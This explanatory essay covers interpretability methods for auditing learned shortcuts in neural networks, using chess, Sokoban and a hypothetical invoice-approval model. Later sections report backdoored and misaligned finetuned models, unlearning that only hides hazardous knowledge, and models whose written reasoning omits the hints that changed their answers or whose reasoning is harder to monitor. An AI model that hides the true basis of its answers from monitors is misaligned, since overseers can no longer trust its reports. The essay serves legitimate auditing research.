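A network that looks ahead still has heuristics, and the two can give different answers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied this in Leela by removing the contribution of later layers to find the move the network would have chosen after each layer. It found 8,648 puzzles in which at least one intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output didn't. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

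Look-ahead still seemed to work normally in the puzzles Leela failed. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles Leela solved. The connection from the third move's square to the first move's square also remained important. In 97% of cases, the network's separate estimate of its chances of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

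The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. Its later layers gave increasing weight to safety, such as protecting the king and avoiding threats. When the researchers reduced the weight on the opponent's threats in one of the last layers, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before the change, and failed 129 that it had solved.

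This supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides look-ahead, but the intervention may also help simply by making the network more aggressive, since puzzles reward aggressive moves. That would help even where look-ahead had found nothing, and with the intervention the network solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before.

Leela didn't learn these mistakes directly from the search that produces its training data. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary positions, where playing safe is usually right. Most of the correct answers disappear in the last layer, but the network plays about 600 Elo points worse without it.

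### Does a network search only when it needs to?

Soar opens a subgoal only when its rules don't settle a decision. A trained network might similarly rely on heuristics when the answer is clear and search when it isn't. The Sokoban network does something like this by walking in circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such detours in their 2024 study. The detours reduced the agent's reward and moved no boxes, and most began within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a detour, the plan was less complete than at comparable moments in other levels (an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68%). The plan then improved about 60% faster than usual. When the researchers gave the network six steps to wait at the start, about three quarters of the early detours disappeared. A version trained with a smaller penalty for standing still often stood still instead of circling.

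So the network has learned to take more time when its plan is poor. Without that time, it sometimes pushed the first box onto a target too soon and made the level unsolvable. The same weights extend the routes on every pass, so the network doesn't switch from heuristics to search. Its heuristics are part of the same process. For example, the weights for continuing straight are stronger than those for turning, so the network favors straight routes where possible.

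Leela can't take extra time within a single pass, but look-ahead could still matter more in some positions than in others. Cruz found that one attention head was more important when checkmate was near and another when it wasn't. This shows that the mechanism depends on the type of position, but not that it depends on how uncertain the quick answer is.

The existing chess experiments can't show whether Leela relies on look-ahead mainly when its quick answer is uncertain, because they used puzzles chosen to be difficult for heuristics. A direct test would also need ordinary positions. Researchers could separate positions where the early layers already strongly favour one move from those where several moves are close, then block look-ahead in both groups. If Leela does rely on look-ahead mainly when uncertain, its play should worsen more in the second group. This test isn't yet possible for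 language models, because the rhyme experiments have not identified a search that could be switched on or off.

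## How to audit a learned shortcut

An auditor can print a Soar chunk, block it and, if recording was on, trace each condition back to the rule it came from. These methods don't work directly on a neural network. Researchers have partial substitutes, but their value depends on how closely the network's training resembles chunking.

### Where training resembles chunking

Chunking and training can both replace step-by-step work with a direct response. That response ignores parts of the situation, so it can be right on the cases that produced it and wrong on others. Interpretability researchers don't seem to have drawn this comparison with Soar or explanation-based learning, so the comparison is an inference, and it fails in several places.

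The biggest difference between chunking in Soar and training a neural network is that chunking uses a trace of how a result was reached. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes chunking as composing the rule firings and memory retrievals that led to a result, so there is a reason for every condition in the new rule. Neural network training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, shifts all the weights slightly, and discards the calculation. It never derives any conditions, and nothing guarantees that the network tests the features that make an answer right.

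Suppose a company trains a model to approve or reject invoices. The model should compare the bank account on each invoice with the one on file, because fraudsters send invoices in a real supplier's name with their own account number. But nearly all the training invoices from familiar suppliers have the right account, so a model that only checks for a familiar name makes few mistakes. An explanation-based learner with the right domain theory would include the account number in its rule, because its proof that the payment is safe would depend on it. The company's model is trained without such a proof, so it may learn to check only the name.

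An auditor can also check a chunk against the reasoning it was compiled from. The same is true of a network that learned from a search program, or from written steps that researchers later removed. A network that learned only from right answers may never have had any explicit reasoning to compile, as with the language model that adds without carrying digits. The auditor then needs an outside standard, such as the company's rules for payments.

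When a chunk is too narrow to match, Soar reaches an impasse and works out the answer. A neural network has no impasses and produces an output for every input, so when one shortcut doesn't apply, other heuristics supply an answer that may look just as confident.

The utility problem applies least to neural networks. A standard transformer runs every token through the same layers, so a useless shortcut doesn't slow it down, although attention takes more work as the text gets longer. The shortcut is more likely to cause errors or take up capacity the network could have used for something else. Delay is still a problem when the model can decide how much to write before answering, or when an agent loads stored skills.

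### Why random tests miss rare failures

The simplest way to audit the invoice model is to try it on random invoices. If it fails on a fraction p of them, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that fail | Chance that 200 random tests find a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 3,000 |
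| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 30,000 |

If 200 tests find no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. For a company with a million invoices a year, that could still mean up to about 15,000 mistakes a year.

The failure rate can also change after the tests. Changed account numbers may be rare in ordinary business, but a fraudster who discovers that the model ignores them can use one every time.

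An auditor who already suspects the account number needs far fewer tests. Changing it on 20 invoices from familiar suppliers would expose the problem almost at once. The difficulty is knowing what to suspect, and this is the main reason to look inside the model. An audit has four questions to answer:

| Question | Method in Soar | Nearest method for a network |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shortcut test? | Print the chunk | Attribution and interventions |
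| Does it agree with explicit reasoning? | Block the chunk and let the subgoal run | Ablation, or comparison with a longer derivation |
| What produced it? | Read the explainer's record | Training-data attribution and saved copies of the network |
| Does anything visible remain when it is used? | Log the rules that fire | Read the model's written reasoning or its internal activity |

### What does the shortcut test?

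Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or of the network's internal activity, contributed to an output. The method in *Circuit Tracing* works on one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs, which are the parts of each layer that contain its neurons. The transcoder has millions of features, but only a few are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret.
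2. They run the prompt and record the active features. Where the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. They hold the model's attention fixed. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight.
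4. They draw these contributions as a graph, remove the least influential parts, and group and label the rest.

For an invoice, such a graph might show that "approve" depended heavily on a feature for familiar suppliers and hardly at all on the account number.

Error nodes have no explanation, so the graph explains only the influence that bypasses them. Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 90% of its input from the prompt and 10% from another error node. Each step is 90% explained, so the graph's completeness score is 90%. But a reader can trace only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the influence back to the prompt, which is the graph's replacement score. With five such steps, the replacement score would fall to 59%.

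*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four transcoder designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion weights. Over 100 prompts, the best design had an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617, which means that about 38% of the influence on the model's answers came from error nodes. Small models are easier to explain, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion weights. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, but auditors are often more interested in the model's mistakes.

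The unexplained part of a model can be essential. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses an earlier study in which the circuits people interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. A score of 1 would mean that a circuit works as well as the whole model. Removing the error nodes, which contain the unexplained part, severely disrupted the model.

Averages also hide the cases where the method fails completely. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and probably imitated the model poorly on text this strange. That is a serious weakness for an audit, because hidden conditions are most likely to matter on rare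 and strange inputs.

#### What the graph leaves out

The graph holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature on the tokens following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. For this reason, the researchers found the graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts.

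The graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a reader has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Soar's chunks have a similar gap when a result depends on the absence of a fact in the subgoal. In both cases, someone has to guess which absent feature or fact mattered.

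Labels can also be too broad. The researchers had labeled many features as making the model say a particular word, but there were so many of these that each seemed to represent something narrower. To check, they wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model says "during", so the label "say 'during'" was overgeneral.

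Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

#### Checking the graph with interventions

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, and the model may work differently. When *Circuit Tracing* used a separate transcoder for each layer on a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder skipped the intermediate steps, much as a chunk does, and reduced the path to features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to strengthen each other.

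Researchers therefore test the graph by changing features in the actual model. When *Circuit Tracing* switched features off, the effects on later features roughly followed the order the graphs predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match). It also disturbed the model and its replacement in the same way. Their responses were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is a better guide to single steps than to a long chain.

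An intervention also needs a control, because almost any large disturbance may change a network's answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a random set of features as the control, with the same number from each layer as the labeled set and none that belong to a labeled concept. If switching off 20 "familiar supplier" features changes the model's verdict and switching off 20 random ones doesn't, the label is probably relevant.

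This result still applies only to the invoices the auditor tried. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the corrected replacement model matches the original only on the input it was built for, because its error terms are specific to that input. An attribution graph is therefore closer to the trace of one firing than to a printed chunk, which lists the conditions for every situation in which it could fire. The auditor has to work out the general condition from many graphs.

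### Can researchers read single neurons?

Auditors wouldn't need transcoders if they could interpret the model's own neurons. Most researchers had given up on this because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several of them. When Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

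In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was largely mistaken. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and preliminarily estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

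Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of trained substitute, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

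One example shows why the output matters. A neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's position on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's average error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

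The replies questioned how widely this holds. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post doesn't test Cammarata's 90% estimate, but that test is planned next. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the findings apply to models with unpublished designs. In an older study of the image network AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand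 than those based on the main directions in which the network's activity varied.

Most of these results are compatible, because a neuron can be easy to read even if the model uses hundreds of thousands of them at once. Single neurons in open language models now look much more readable than they did in 2023, but an auditor still has to work out what they do together. This can be hard, as in the arithmetic experiments, where no single rule determined whether a sum came out right.

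The 2.9% figure is also weak evidence about rare behavior. Suppose the weak activations matter for only one token in 1,000, and switching them off doubles the error on those tokens. If the error on those tokens was average to begin with, the average error over all tokens rises by only 0.1%. Tests of the descriptions can miss rare behavior too. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving "Tornado". A description that omitted this role would still pass most tests, because it is easy to tell a passage about Colorado from random text.

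### Does it agree with explicit reasoning?

Soar's blocking test works because the old rules remain and take over when the chunk is gone. The equivalent for a network is ablation, in which researchers set a component's activity to zero, or to its average, and run the input again. If the answer changes, the component probably contributed to it. But the network doesn't open a subgoal to work out the right answer, as Soar does. The remaining components just compute an output without the ablated one, so ablation can reveal a dependence without revealing whether the shortcut was correct.

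Ablation can also miss a dependence. If two groups of neurons both detect familiar suppliers, removing either one may change nothing. An auditor who suspects this would have to remove components in combination, and 200 components form 19,900 pairs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

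A better substitute for the subgoal is to have the model reason explicitly. The auditor asks for an immediate verdict on each invoice, then has the model, in a separate run, copy out both account numbers and compare them digit by digit before deciding. If the two verdicts differ on 10 invoices out of 1,000, the auditor can check those 10 by hand instead of all 1,000. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance.

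Agreement between the two answers is weaker evidence. Both may rest on the same mistaken belief, or the model may use the shortcut to reach its answer and then write steps to fit it. When the answers disagree, the longer derivation may be the wrong one.

Direct answers match longer ones more closely on some tasks than on others. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give direct answers, using answers the models had previously reached by one of four longer methods. The direct answers were about as good in many cases, but not when the longer method was a chain of thought for mathematics. A model whose direct answers are as good as its longer ones on reading tasks may therefore still do worse with direct answers on arithmetic. For a network trained to imitate a search program, the auditor can run the search, as researchers did with the chess puzzles that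 Leela's network failed.

Blocking a shortcut is also different from removing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the models questions would have missed this. Robo-Soar's correction worked similarly, since the old chunk stayed in memory and took effect again whenever the new one didn't match.

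### What produced it?

Soar's explainer can trace a condition to one rule firing in one subgoal. A network's behavior may come from millions of small updates, so an auditor can at best estimate which training examples mattered most.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the model's error on a test case would change if one training example had been missing:

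change in error ≈ g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example) / n

Here n is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the error on that case would change with a small change in each weight. H is a matrix that describes how these gradients change as the weights move. If the result is large and positive, the model would have done worse on the test case without the example, so the example probably helped it learn that answer.

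For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has converged and that removing the example would change the weights only slightly. If the model learned to trust familiar names from 10,000 similar invoices, removing any one of them would make almost no difference. Adding up their estimated influences might identify the group, but the approximation becomes less reliable as the group gets larger. The surest check is to retrain the model without the suspected examples, but this usually takes too much compute for a large model.

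Even a correct list of examples doesn't show what the model learned from them. An invoice from a familiar supplier also has a familiar layout, a usual amount and a correct account number, so the auditor would still need interventions to find out which of these features the model uses.

Saved copies from different stages of training can show when a shortcut appeared and whether it replaced something else. Cammarata used this approach to follow the "iy" neuron, and the arithmetic study used it to look for an earlier step-by-step method. If the invoice model began to ignore account numbers soon after the company added a new set of examples, those examples would be the first thing to check. The timing alone wouldn't prove that they caused the change, and the saved copies wouldn't show a brief change that began and ended between them.

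An auditor can more easily investigate a behavior that came from finetuning, a later and smaller round of training, because they can compare the model with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron on models with planted behaviors. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviors and showed that finetuning reused functions that neurons already had.

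This is good evidence that such comparisons can work, but planted behaviors are probably easier to find than accidental ones. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the behavior appeared. If the shortcut developed gradually during main training, any earlier version without it will also lack some of the model's other abilities.

### Does anything visible remain when it is used?

Chunking makes subgoals disappear, so an auditor can't inspect them. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, which helps with this problem only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

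One test is to alter the model's written steps. Suppose a model multiplies 12 by 34 and writes the partial products 48 and 360. The auditor changes 48 to 58 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the written number. If it still answers 408, it may have computed the product internally, or noticed the error and corrected it.

Another test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Anthropic's researchers ran this test with multiple-choice questions in 2025. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. A reader would usually have seen a plausible argument that left out the hint. The invoice model might similarly write that the payment details are in order when it has only recognized the supplier's name.

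Those models are old, but the problem remains. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer models can therefore do more of their reasoning where a reader won't see it, though these findings don't mean that the steps they write are false.

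Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models to monitoring them and investigating unwanted behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model if it can detect the kind of reasoning that matters.

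Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's later activity, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into words the model is ready to use. It revealed reasoning that didn't appear in the output. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate results a model had used.

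Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the concepts a model can report sit on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A well-practised shortcut is likely to be part of that processing, where the lens finds least. If a model multiplies 12 by 34 without forming partial products such as 48 (12 × 4), there are none for the lens to find. If the model forms them but can't report them, the lens may still miss them.

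An auditor can partly separate these cases by first testing the lens on invoices where the model has to copy out and compare the account numbers. The lens should show some sign of a match or a mismatch there. If it does, and that sign is missing when the model gives an immediate verdict, the model has probably skipped the comparison. The auditor can then change the account numbers on a few familiar invoices and see whether the model still approves them.
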